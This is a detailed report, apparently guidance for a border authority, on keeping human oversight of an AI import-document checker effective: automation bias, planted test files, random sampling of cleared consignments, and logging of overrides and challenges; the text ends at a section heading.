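People miss rare targets more often than common ones. In an artificial baggage-screening task that Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was reduced from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when threats are rare, people look at fewer objects, decide sooner that a bag is safe and become less willing to report a threat.

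Experience doesn't necessarily protect against this. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) tested people who check identity documents at work, including border officers, police officers, security guards and bar staff. In one experiment, about 700 people, more than a third of them such professionals, compared a video of a face with a passport photograph 100 times. The passport belonged to someone else in 10%, 50% or 90% of the comparisons. The rarity of mismatches affected the professionals' judgements much as it affected everyone else's.

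This task is closer to a port's document checks than searching baggage images is, but the participants were comparing faces, and the researchers kept the documents' other features constant. A missing signature is easier to define than a doubtful resemblance, so a checklist may keep officers from missing simple faults. Judging a slightly wrong stamp is more like comparing faces, and officers might well start accepting such stamps if they almost never see a forged one.

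### Planting test documents in live work

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports test screeners with fake ones. A threat image projection system adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag. The screener gets immediate feedback, and the airport records the share of these images each screener detects. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the airport they studied, screeners detected 88% of the inserted images.

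In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the 250 real displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%.

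The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When they planted only Ts, people became no better at finding the other target, an O. A port that plants only certificates with missing signatures should therefore not expect officers to find more forged stamps.

Chen and Howe obtained a less favourable result when they compared planted targets with double reading, in which two people examine every image, at the same workload. Planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. Each of their two experiments had only 34 participants, but the comparison is useful because a port could instead spend the extra time on a second officer. Weatherford and colleagues add that in face-matching studies, people kept accepting rare fakes even after bursts of frequent ones. Becker and colleagues cite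 research in which detection was higher at airports with the system, but the airport results are hard to assess because the performance data are classified.

At a port, a planted file would appear in an officer's queue like any other, with a certificate, an invoice and a packing list. It would contain one known fault, such as an altered approval number, and the system would sometimes falsely mark it "clear". Once the officer decided, the screen would show that the file was a test and what the fault was. Some planted files should instead have sound papers, as in the trial's test set, but here with a wrong flag.

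Suppose an officer reads 800 cleared files a month, of which, on average, fewer than one is faulty. Adding 40 faulty test files would raise the share of faulty files from about 0.1% to nearly 5%. At £20 a file, the test files would cost £800 a month. If detection rose by about 6 percentage points, as in the letter experiment, the officer would catch one additional faulty consignment roughly every 21 months, at a cost of about £16,500. That is well below the £50,000 of harm assumed earlier for a miss. All these figures are illustrative, and the result of the letter experiment cannot be assumed to hold for certificates.

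The files also measure how well officers check. If an officer catches 32 of the 40, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 65% and 90%, so one month's score is a poor basis for judging an individual. Results pooled over many officers are more useful. If officers catch 80% of the planted faults when the screen shows no verdict but only 50% when it shows "clear" (illustrative figures), the difference directly measures automation bias among the authority's staff.

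Planted documents have risks that a picture of a gun does not. An officer who finds a false certificate may phone the customs agent or alert the Polish authorities, so the test has to end before anyone makes outside contact. The program must keep planted files out of IPAFFS, the official statistics and the list of certificate numbers already used. The files should name fictitious traders so that no real importer gets a bad record.

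Officers may also recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and found that 34% contained visible flaws or unrealistic scenarios. Officers might spot a planted certificate because it uses an old template or names a lorry that isn't on the day's arrivals list. They would then learn to find tests rather than faults, particularly if managers used the scores for discipline. The authority should tell officers that it plants documents, but not when.

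### Comparing other remedies

In live work, as in the trial, officers can reach their own verdict before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduced over-reliance in earlier research on people. But an officer who reads the whole file first saves no time, so the authority might limit the practice to one file in ten and to the fields where an error could do the most harm.

Having officers judge each file before they see the system's verdict also shows how often the verdict changes their minds, and whether the change is right. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a measure of automation bias that counts how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. Suppose officers change their minds on 30 of 1,000 files after seeing the system's verdict. If 22 changes correct a mistake and 8 introduce one, officers make 14 fewer mistakes overall, but they have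 abandoned 8 correct judgements.

A warning from an independent source may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases, each with a suggestion from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other LLMs. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and half the suggestions were wrong, so there were far more errors for the traffic light to flag than there would be at a port. The result still gives some support for showing officers when a second, different reader disagrees.

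Requiring a written reason can discourage officers from disagreeing with a result, even if it is meant to make them think. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra effort. If officers can accept a result with one click but must complete a form to reject it, the process will favour acceptance. Both choices should take about the same effort. For example, an officer could accept a clearance by clicking on the seal number and signature on the page, or reject it by picking a reason from a list.

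Officers need protected time, since nobody can check 20 fields in a minute, but time alone may not be enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure and automation bias as mixed. Chen and Howe report that simply making people search longer for rare targets did not reduce misses when the search was difficult. Officers therefore need time set aside for a specific task, such as comparing critical fields with the page.

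Officers might stay familiar with faulty documents if they alternated between flagged files, where about 15% are faulty in the illustrative example, and cleared files, where almost none are. However, Chen and Howe say the effect of seeing frequent targets wears off over a few dozen trials. If the same is true of certificates, officers would need to change queues several times a day, and a monthly rota would achieve little.

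Regular practice without the system guards against a gradual loss of skill. In its discussion of the workshop, the FSA Science Council warns that essential skills could deteriorate, particularly in small organisations, and that inspectors may gradually hand over too much responsibility to automated systems. These warnings are expert opinions, not measurements. But very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their junior colleagues did, and officers who have only confirmed a computer's readings may never gain that kind of experience.

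Working one day a month without the system would take about 5% of an officer's time. On that day the officer would check complete files manually, including handwritten certificates and unfamiliar products, and a senior colleague would review some of the results. New officers probably need a longer period of manual work before they use the system. The practice also prepares staff for software outages.

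### When human review protects a faulty system

Some people object that human oversight can make a faulty system acceptable without making it much safer, which is a more serious charge than that officers make mistakes. Suppose a document checker misses too many faulty consignments to work alone. The authority requires an officer to approve each result, then describes the system as safe because a human decides. If the officer nearly always agrees, this adds little protection. But the authority now has an answer for critics, less reason to repair the software and an employee to blame when something goes wrong.

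Suppose the system misses 10 consignments. If officers read every cleared file and catch 80% of the misses, as the safety plan assumes, two will get through. But if they catch only 20% when they see the word "clear", eight will get through, four times as many as the plan assumed. That 20% is close to the inexperienced radiologists' success rate when they were given wrong suggestions.

One argument for human review is that officers correct many wrongful holds, so it can be valuable to importers even if it catches few missed consignments. The authority should not use this as evidence that review also protects the public. A weaker argument is that removing the officer would let all 10 through. This is true, but it is a reason to keep the officer, not to use a system that misses so many.

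Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. The FSA Science Council wants named, competent people to be responsible for safety processes, and cites a 2025 warning from the Law Commission that autonomous AI could cause harm for which nobody is liable. But holding an officer responsible is fair only if that officer has the time, evidence and authority to disagree with the system. Otherwise, responsibility should rest with the managers who approved the system and set the workload.

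The objection is strongest where nobody has measured how many faults officers catch. An authority can answer it by assuming in its safety calculations that human review catches nothing, until tests with planted documents show how many faults officers find when they can see the system's verdict. If the system and officers together still perform too poorly, the authority should return that type of document to full manual checking, even if an officer has been signing off every file.

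## Random human sampling of cleared consignments

To find real consignments that the system has wrongly cleared, officers have to check a random sample of cleared consignments in full. Planted documents measure how well officers catch faults that a colleague has thought of, but they give no information about these wrongly cleared consignments.

### Why the flagged files are not enough

In the running example, the system flags 585 of 10,000 consignments, and officers find that 90 of those are non-compliant. If the officers examine only flagged consignments, they can't work out the system's sensitivity. It is 90% if the system missed 10 non-compliant consignments, 50% if it missed 90, and 10% if it missed 810, but the officers' records would be the same in each case. These records contain selective outcome data, meaning they show whether a consignment was compliant only if the system flagged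 it.

A rise in the share of inspections that find faults can hide a growing problem in cargo that is not inspected. The Australian National Audit Office, in *Responding to non-compliance with biosecurity requirements* (2021), examined how the agriculture department keeps out foreign pests and diseases. Between July 2015 and December 2020, the share of inspected commercial cargo that broke the rules rose from about 30% to about 40%. This could mean that the department had become better at choosing what to inspect. But random checks suggested that faults were also becoming more common in the sea containers it did not normally inspect, rising from 1.8% of consignments in 2015–16 to 9.6% in 2019–20. Part of that rise came from the department recording more types of fault from February 2019, but ordinary inspection results would not have shown any of it.

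Retraining the system only on the files it flagged leaves its errors about cleared files uncorrected. In another illustrative example, poultry arrives from countries A and B, and 2% of the consignments from each have faulty papers. The system initially estimates the fault rate at 3% for A and 0.5% for B, and it flags all consignments from any country with an estimate above 1%. Officers check the files from A and find faults in 2% of them, so the developers correct that estimate to 2%. Nobody checks the files from B, so the estimate for B stays at 0.5% however often the developers retrain the system. If officers read 300 randomly chosen files from B, they would find about six with faults.

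The damage is greater if developers label every cleared consignment as compliant. The 10 missed consignments then enter the training data as examples of good papers, and the next version is more likely to clear others like them. If developers leave cleared consignments out of the training data, they avoid that mistake but still have no examples of what the system misses.

Insurers have the same difficulty with fraudulent claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong characteristics of fraud, and recommends investigating some claims for the information they would provide. The FSA Science Council records that the abattoir group at its workshop wanted a "closed-loop" cycle in which real-world outcomes feed back into retraining. For a document checker, those outcomes need to include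 results from cleared consignments as well as held ones.

### Drawing and checking the sample

The US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) distinguishes between sampling for detection, in which inspectors choose the loads most likely to contain a problem, and sampling for information, in which they choose loads at random to estimate how common the problem is. APHIS's *Agricultural Quarantine Inspection Monitoring (AQIM) Handbook* (2024) explains that nobody can properly measure how well targeting works without a baseline from random sampling.

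The draw starts from a complete list of consignments. When a notification arrives, a program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the consignment if the number is below a set limit, for example 0.032. It should do this before the system gives its verdict. If the program drew only from cleared consignments, officers would know that every file in the sample had passed, and hiding the verdict would be pointless. With a limit of 0.032, the program selects about 320 of the 10,000 consignments, and the system clears about 300 of those.

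Officers shouldn't choose the sample themselves. APHIS gives the example of an officer who takes the boxes nearest the door of a container, so those at the far end have no chance of being selected. A trader who hides undeclared meat behind properly certified pallets relies on officers doing this. Picking boxes arbitrarily isn't random either, because the officer may avoid some without noticing.

For each selected consignment, an officer does a full document check from the original page images, without seeing the system's readings or verdict. If the exporting country has a register, the officer also confirms the certificate against it. The program then selects part of the sample, perhaps one consignment in ten, for a physical check.

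The physical check has to be thorough, or a clean result means little. In Australia's random programme, importers' staff unload the whole container while an officer watches. US inspectors open only some of the boxes in a shipment, but they examine everything in each box they open. They take the number of boxes from a table based on the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of finding a problem when no box is picked twice. If 10% of 1,000 boxes had a problem, opening about 30 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 2% did, inspectors would need to open about 140.

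The authority records the result of every check and the probability that the program would select that consignment, which here is 3.2% for the document check and 0.32% for the physical check. It also records checks that officers could not complete, and doesn't replace them with easier ones. APHIS's *AQIM Program Fiscal Year Summary Report* for fiscal year 2025 prohibits such substitutions. If inspectors select a container to look for pests in its wooden packaging and find no wood, they must keep it in the sample and record a negative result. Replacing it with a container that has wooden pallets would make the problem look more common than it is.

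### What 300 checks can show

In the illustrative example, the system clears 9,415 consignments, 10 of which are non-compliant. A random sample of 300 contains none of the 10 about 72% of the time. The authority should therefore expect a clean result from this system, but a much worse system would also be quite likely to produce one. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1%, or about 94 missed consignments.

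Officers would need to check about 2,440 cleared consignments, more than a quarter of the total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10. At 15 minutes a file, as assumed earlier, that would take about 610 hours.

If officers find no missed consignments in a random sample of cleared ones, dividing three by the share they checked gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible number of misses, as long as the share is small. That number is about 94 if they checked 3.2% and 300 if they checked 1%, whether the port handles ten thousand consignments or a million.

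Small monthly samples become more useful when the authority combines them. If this stream represents a month's traffic, officers who check 300 cleared consignments a month will check 3,600 in a year, out of about 113,000. The system will have missed 120 in that time, and the chance that none of them appears in the sample is about 2%. If the whole year's sample were clean, the limit would still be about 94 misses, but for the year rather than the month. However, the authority can combine months only while the system stays the same, because results from before a major software update apply to a system it no longer uses.

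When officers do find faults in the sample, they can estimate how many non-compliant consignments the system missed in total. Suppose they check 1,000 of the 9,415 cleared consignments and find two that are non-compliant. The best estimate is 2 ÷ 1,000 × 9,415, or about 19 missed consignments, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to about 68. If the system caught 90 non-compliant consignments, that interval puts its sensitivity between 57% and 98%. The range is wide, but without the sample the authority could not have ruled out a sensitivity as low as 10%.

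### Sampling some products and origins more heavily

An authority can learn more from the same number of checks if it has some idea where the misses are. It divides cleared consignments into groups, or strata, by product and origin, and samples some groups at a higher rate. In this illustrative example, officers have time for 300 checks.

| Cleared consignments | Number | Non-compliant | Checks if spread evenly | Checks if concentrated |
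|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish from rarely seen origins | 415 | 6 | 13 | 200 |
| Meat from regular suppliers | 3,000 | 2 | 96 | 50 |
| All other goods | 6,000 | 2 | 191 | 50 |

Spreading the checks evenly gives a 28% chance of including at least one of the 10 non-compliant consignments, and concentrating them on the fish consignments raises that chance to about 98%.

The estimate must then account for the different sampling rates. Suppose officers find three faults among the fish and none elsewhere. They checked 200 of 415 fish consignments, so each fault represents about two, and the estimate is about six misses. If nobody had recorded the selection probabilities, an analyst might divide three by 300, multiply by 9,415 and report 94. The same correction is routine in surveys. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Annual report 2024–25* describes a farm survey that includes a higher proportion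 of large farms than small ones, then weights each farm to remove the resulting bias.

Good strata contain similar consignments, and past results can help define the strata. APHIS began collecting data on pests in shipments of live plants in 2016. It planned to start using those data on 30 September 2018 to set sampling rates by country of origin and type of plant material (APHIS, 2018).

Stratifying can't make up for too few checks. If 50 files sampled from the 6,000 other goods are all clean, there could still be about 350 misses among those goods, so the concentrated sample gives a good estimate for fish and a very poor one for everything else. If the authority divides its traffic too finely, it will learn little about any group. Spreading 300 checks over 30 combinations of product and origin gives only 10 checks each, and 10 clean files are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

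The choice of strata can also be wrong. If the serious faults are in meat from regular suppliers, an authority that moves its checks to rare fish becomes less likely to find them. Every stratum therefore needs some random checks, even the strata that everyone considers safe.

### National programmes in the United States and Australia

Border authorities have used random inspection for years, mainly to look for pests in goods rather than faults in documents. An early APHIS description of the US programme set out 3,650 inspections a year, or ten a day, at each selected airport, border crossing and mail facility. At cargo facilities, APHIS planned to inspect 400 shipments a year. Inspectors chose the shipments at random but examined each one completely.

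The current cargo samples are small at each port. The table shows APHIS's figures for the number of weekly inspections and the percentage that led to remedial action, such as treating, destroying or returning the goods.

| Cargo | Ports | Weekly samples per port | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh produce and flowers by air | 12 | 2 | 5% | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| Fresh produce and flowers by sea | 8 | 2 | 5% | 7% | 8% | 3% |
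| Wooden packaging by sea | 19 | 2 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Italian tiles by sea | 6 | 2 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Lorries from Canada | 6 | at least 6 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Lorries from Mexico | 3 | 2–8 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The national figures can show large changes. Eight ports that each inspect two shipments a week make about 830 inspections a year, so the fall from 8% to 3% for fresh produce by sea is too big to be chance alone, assuming the ports completed their samples. The fall could still reflect a change in the goods or in how carefully inspectors looked. A single port's figures are much less precise. If a port finds three problems in its 104 inspections a year, its true rate could be anywhere between 0.6% and about 8%.

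The results also apply only to goods that inspectors could have selected for the sample. The US air and sea samples leave out frozen goods, seeds, and cargo that officials cleared before departure, among other categories. The samples cover arriving cargo in general, so the percentages aren't miss rates for consignments that another check has cleared. US customs has a separate random examination programme, COMPEX, but APHIS lists only its name.

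Australia's Cargo Compliance Verification (CCV) programme is closer to what a port would need for an AI document checker, because it concentrates on consignments that would not normally face inspection. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Know more about CCV* explains that officers compare the goods, packing materials and container with the documents the importer submitted. They also look for soil, insects, and animal or plant material. If they find a serious fault, the department may inspect the importer's later consignments until the importer rebuilds a good record.

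Even a well-designed sample can't support conclusions about traffic outside it. The department draws its sample from full containers arriving by sea. To estimate how many non-compliant consignments the department had missed, the audit office applied the sample's non-compliance rate to all uninspected commercial sea cargo, including loose goods and shared containers. The monthly estimate rose from about 2,000 in July 2015 to about 20,000 in December 2020, but for about a seventh of the cargo it depends on unsampled types having the same non-compliance rate as full containers.

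Random sampling can be slow to expand, as it was for air cargo in Australia. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Cargo Compliance Verification (CCV) survey of imported commercial air cargo* (2016) announced a two-week random survey that November, partly to find out how regular checks could work. More than four years later, the department still did not routinely monitor the faults it missed in commercial air cargo, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

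The same audit gives a rare result for document work. In 2019–20 the department completed all its planned random reviews of staff who assess import documents, and 6% of the reviews found that staff had not followed the requirements. The 6% isn't a rate of missed consignments, because a procedural lapse doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong clearance. But the completed reviews show that an authority can keep up random reviews of document checks, which don't require moving or storing goods.

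### Mixing random checks with targeted ones

Fraud researchers have studied how to divide a limited number of checks between the most suspicious cases (usually called exploitation) and cases that would teach the system something new (exploration).

*GraphFC* (2023) is an example of pure exploitation in customs inspection. Its model ranks import declarations by two predicted values, and inspectors check only the highest-ranked. The paper deals with undervaluation, in which an importer understates the price to avoid duty, and assumes that officers have inspected only a small fraction of past declarations. The model can also use the uninspected declarations, but nobody knows which of those were fraudulent. A declaration that never reaches the top of the ranking is never inspected, so the model's predictions about it are not tested.

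*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) sets aside part of the investigators' workload for exploration. If they can check 100 payments a day, for example, they might take 90 from the top of the ranking and 10 from elsewhere. Choosing the 10 at random is simplest, but according to the paper, it may waste checks on payments the model already classifies with high confidence. Investigators could instead choose the payments the model classifies with the least confidence, those with a fraud probability near 50%, or choose mostly these and occasionally a random one.

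Checking uncertain cases is often a better use of an officer's time than random checks for training a model, but it is a poor way to find the model's confident mistakes. Good forgeries tend to score well, so a program that checks only uncertain files will miss them. Random checks of confidently cleared consignments could find these forgeries, even though such checks can seem wasteful.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* proposes a compromise in which each claim's chance of selection is proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. Suppose one of ten claims has a predicted probability of 20% and the other nine have 2% each. An insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claim would pick the 20% claim every time. Under the proposed method, it would pick that claim about 53% of the time and each of the others about 5% of the time. A port that used this method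 would need to set a minimum chance for every consignment, because a forgery that the system rated as almost certainly lawful would otherwise hardly ever be selected.

The division can also change as results come in. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) describes an algorithm that keeps a set of selection strategies and uses the more successful ones more often. It reports that the method works surprisingly well on benchmark datasets. But at a port, such an algorithm would tend to cut back random checks because they rarely find anything, even though a run of clean random checks is useful evidence.

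These studies don't establish what share of a port's checks should be random. They concern payments, insurance claims and customs values, and a method that catches more card fraud may not help with veterinary certificates. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* also notes that comparing methods on real cases would require a random sample of claims in which investigators had established whether fraud took place, which few organisations have.

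A port can avoid part of this problem by using a fixed random sample to estimate misses and separately choosing uncertain files to improve the system. If it combines the results without weighting them, the uncertain files will make misses look more common than they are.

### The cost to officers and honest traders

The obvious objection is that nearly all random checks find nothing. In the illustrative example, officers who check 300 files a month find about one missed consignment every three months, and the other 899 or so files are in order. Officers could have spent that time on suspicious loads, and importers who did nothing wrong may have to wait.

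Under the costs and detection rate assumed earlier, the document checks still prevent more harm than they cost. About 0.11% of cleared consignments are non-compliant, so a random check costing £20 prevents about £42 of harm on average. The 300 checks cost £6,000 and prevent about £12,700 of harm. These figures exclude the value of knowing the miss rate.

The objection is much stronger when officers can't get through all the suspicious files. In the earlier staffing example, reading a file from the 2% risk group prevented £800 of harm on average, compared with £95 for a random file from the 8,400 that nobody read. Moving 300 checks from the 2% risk group to random files would therefore allow about £211,500 more harm a month. A port in that position might reasonably settle for 50 random checks, at a cost of about £35,000. Dropping them altogether is harder to justify, because the authority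 could then no longer tell whether the low-risk group is still low-risk.

Delays depend mainly on the type of check. Officers can often finish a random document check while the goods are still travelling, but a physical check is more disruptive. For its random inspections, the Australian Department of Agriculture (2023) tells importers to allow at least two hours and provide enough staff to unload the whole container. The other containers in the consignment must stay sealed until the officer has released the selected one. The department doesn't charge for the inspection if the goods comply, but the importer still pays for the labour and loses time.

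Few traders would face random physical checks often. If 0.32% of consignments get one, an importer who brings in one load a month can expect a check about every 26 years, and a large importer with 20 loads a week about three a year. At the earlier illustrative cost of £500 a hold, 30 physical checks on compliant goods would cost importers £15,000 a month, compared with £247,500 for the system's 495 wrongful holds. An authority could pay that £15,000 itself, since it did not suspect those importers of anything, and it could inspect chilled goods first. APHIS advises ports to tell customs brokers about random monitoring in advance and to be realistic about holding goods that would not have waited before.

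### Where random sampling fails

Every estimate from a random sample depends on the people who check it. *Analysis and Data Challenges Associated with Risk-Based Sampling Programs*, by Barney Caton, a plant health specialist at APHIS, lists this among the basic problems of inspection data, along with how often inspectors find pests that are present. If officers catch only 80% of faults, the earlier estimate of 19 misses should be about 24, and a clean sample of 300 is consistent with up to about 118 misses rather than 94. Planted documents can supply the detection rate for this correction, at least for the faults they contain.

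Australia has measured such errors by reinspecting some travellers and mail after staff had finished with them. The audit office reports departmental estimates that, between July 2015 and March 2020, staff wrongly released 16.7% of inspected air travellers who were carrying risky material. For mail, the figure fell from 5.6% in 2015–16 to 0.6% in 2019–20. Flaws in the sampling make these estimates uncertain, and searching luggage differs from checking documents. Even so, the estimates show why an authority shouldn't assume that a full check finds everything.

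Officers can also report faults that aren't there. If they do this for 0.5% of lawful files, 1,000 random checks will produce about five false findings and only one real one. The authority should therefore count a finding as a miss only after a second officer or the exporting country has confirmed it.

Only physical checks can find the 40 consignments with faultless papers in the earlier example. Checking 30 random consignments a month gives about a 12% chance of including at least one of them in a given month, and nearly 80% over a year. A small monthly programme is therefore worth keeping, even though it will find nothing in most months.

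Traders may learn how the sampling works. If officers always take the first ten lorries of the morning, a dishonest trader can send a lorry in the afternoon. US officers sample vehicles during the specialist inspectors' duty hours, so vehicles that arrive at other times have no chance of selection. A program that draws from every notification removes that gap, but traders can still gamble on not being selected. When 3.2% of consignments get a random document check, a smuggler can expect to send about 30 before one is checked.

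A trader who learns of a physical check in advance can also fail to turn up, as some already do at Sevington. If 18% of a random sample disappeared and the rest were clean, the true fault rate could be anywhere between nearly zero and more than 18%. Officers have to follow up the missing consignments, because replacing them would remove the most suspicious ones from the sample.

The most common failure may be that random checks are not done, because they rarely produce an urgent result and managers can easily drop them when staff are short. The Australian National Audit Office found that the agriculture department carried out only 42% of its scheduled random cargo inspections in 2018–19. According to draft reports, the department met its targets the following year for the first time since 2015–16. In the United States, six ports on the Mexican border suspended random cargo monitoring in 2018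 to test APHIS's *Risk-Based Sampling*, which directs inspections according to risk. The test has ended, but APHIS says the suspension will continue until further notice.

Missed checks also distort the result. If officers skip them on the busiest days, the sample comes mostly from quieter days, when both officers and the system may make fewer mistakes. Pressure to meet a target can distort the result further. A 2015 review of Australia's random checks on mail and travellers, quoted by the audit office, found that "sample selections are biased" and that staff had sometimes fabricated or withheld data. APHIS warns that inspectors can also bias samples unintentionally, because those who spend their days looking for violations tend to bring the same habits to random sampling.

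A port can limit these problems by reporting both the number of checks the program selected and the number officers completed, and by having a second officer repeat a few of them. If managers expect a shortage, they can lower the sampling rate beforehand and record the new probability, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. They also need to decide in advance how small the completed sample can get before officers must return to reading more of the cleared files. That is hard to decide during a shortage, because the officers who missed the random checks would also have to do the extra reading.

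## What to log and how to read it

If a random check in June uncovers a forged Polish certificate, the authority will want to know why the system cleared it, whether an officer looked at it, and which earlier loads came in on similar papers. To find out, staff need a record of each decision complete enough for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct it.

### One decision record

In this example record, the software misread the approval number on the folded certificate and a port health officer corrected it. Every reference, number and time is invented.

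| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Consignment | TEST-0417, frozen chicken from Poland |
| Documents | Five page images, with arrival time (4 March, 14:10) and a digital fingerprint for each |
| Machine: value | Approval number 801, certificate page 1, with the coordinates of the rectangle around it |
| Machine: other values | 19 more fields in the same format |
| Machine: versions | OCR software 4.2, language model of 10 February, import rules of 1 March, list of approved plants of 4 March |
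| Machine: scores | 71% for the approval number, 22% probability of non-compliance |
| Machine: verdict | Flag at 14:12, "approval number not on the list" |
| Officer: screen | Verdict, reason and image of the number, but no scores |
| Officer: viewing | Pages 1 and 3, from 14:31:05 to 14:32:40 (95 seconds) |
| Officer: decision | Officer 17 changed 801 to 301 and overrode the flag. Reason: misreading |
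| Officer: challenge | Officer 17 challenged the reading at 14:33. The maintenance team confirmed the error on 6 March |
| Final decision | Official veterinarian 4 released the load at 14:50. Reason: papers in order after correction |
| Later outcome | No physical check, and no report of a fault by 4 June |

The digital fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from the image file. If someone later replaces the page with a corrected certificate, the code no longer matches.

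If the software reads an approval number as 801 and the officer corrects it to 301, the record has to keep both. Many databases have a single field for the approval number, so a correction overwrites the software's reading. The software would then appear to have read the number correctly, and nobody could calculate how often it or the officers make mistakes. The FSA Science Council links keeping machine output separate from human decisions to the "due diligence" defence in the Food Safety Act 1990. That defence is for people accused of food offences, typically businesses, so a border authority would want the separation mainly to measure errors.

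If nobody opened the file, the officer fields should contain "no officer". Software that fills in the name of whoever was on duty creates false evidence of human review.

The record needs to include the software's output as well as the version numbers, because running the software again may not reproduce that output. An LLM may give a different answer to the same page, and the supplier may have replaced the model. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for developers, also recommends unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, so that someone can trace a model back to the data used to train it. At the FSA Science Council's workshop, participants in the session on manufactured foods wanted a date stamp on any use of AI in risk assessments, because the tools will change.

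The last line of the record, "No report of a fault", is the easiest to misread. It doesn't mean that the chicken was compliant, since nobody opened the trailer. Developers therefore shouldn't relabel such entries as "compliant" for retraining.

### Measuring challenges, overrides and time

With records like this, an authority can calculate four figures:

- The challenge rate is the number of results that someone challenged, divided by the number that someone reviewed.
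- The override rate is the number of results that an officer's decision replaced, divided by the number that officers reviewed.
- The share of overrides upheld is the number that a second person found correct, divided by the number that this person checked.
- Time per review runs from opening the file to the decision. The median is more useful than the average, because one officer who goes to lunch with a file open can distort the average.

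Each figure needs to be calculated separately for flagged and cleared files. In the illustrative stream, officers who read every file and made no mistakes would override 495 of 585 flags and 10 of 9,415 clearances. The combined override rate would be about 5%, although the rate would be about 85% for flags and 0.1% for clearances.

Workshop participants wanted the system to log the number of challenges and who made them. A month without challenges may mean that the system made no noticeable errors, that officers were too busy to challenge it, or that the button does not work. In a stream with 495 wrongful holds a month, a month with no challenges would be a reason to investigate.

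Recording who raised each challenge helps to locate the problem. Suppose six officers raise 60 challenges in a month and 45 come from one of them. If that officer handles all the fish certificates, the software may be reading those badly. If all six work from the same queue, either that officer is too suspicious or the other five are letting errors pass, and someone has to read the files to find out which. The workshop's certification group expected logs of challenges and overrides to reveal weaknesses both in a model and in how users interpret it.

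### Why a low override rate proves nothing alone

Officers who accept everything produce the lowest override rate, which managers may mistake for a sign that the system is accurate. The table shows how different habits would affect the 585 flags in the illustrative stream.

| What officers do | Override rate | Overrides upheld | Wrongful holds that stand | Faulty loads released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
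| Judge every flag correctly | 85% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Override 85% of flags at random | 85% | 85% | 74 | 76 |
| Override only the obvious errors | 20% | 100% | 378 | 0 |
| Accept every flag | 0% | none to check | 495 | 0 |

An override rate of 20% means 117 overrides. Even if all 117 were correct, 378 of the 495 wrongful holds would stand, and any mistaken override would increase that number.

A high override rate doesn't prove careful work either. Officers who override 85% of the flags at random have the same override rate as perfect officers, but they release 76 of the 90 faulty loads. A smaller share of their overrides is upheld, but it is still about 85%, because 85% of the flags are wrong. An authority should therefore compare the share of overrides upheld with the share of flags that are wrong. If the two are about the same, officers may be adding nothing.

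The upheld share also does not measure whether officers were right to accept a flag. In the third row it is 100%, yet about four in five of the 468 accepted flags are wrongful holds. A senior officer who reviewed 30 of these flags at random would find about 24 wrongful holds. Authorities should therefore check a sample of accepted flags as well as a sample of overrides.

Hospitals have long dealt with this problem in prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode about 53% of them, and reviewers judged about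 53% of those overrides appropriate.

An alert that is often overridden may still be useful. Clinicians overrode 78% of the alerts about kidney function and 77% of those about allergies, but reviewers judged only 12% of the kidney overrides appropriate, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. A port that loosened its rules on every frequently overridden flag, such as those for faint stamps and rounded weights, could therefore weaken useful checks. The hospital figures aren't a target for ports, since the right override rate depends on how many flags are wrong.

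Even a perfect officer would hardly ever override the AI on files it has cleared. One who reads 800 of these a month would find nothing to override in more than 40% of months. The override rate therefore can't distinguish that officer from one who clicks "accept" without looking. Planted documents can distinguish them, and viewing data may help. An officer who decides in four seconds, or never opens the second page of a two-page certificate, hasn't checked the seal number on it. A long viewing time is weaker evidence that the officer did check, because they may have been on the phone.

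### A simple alarm for drift

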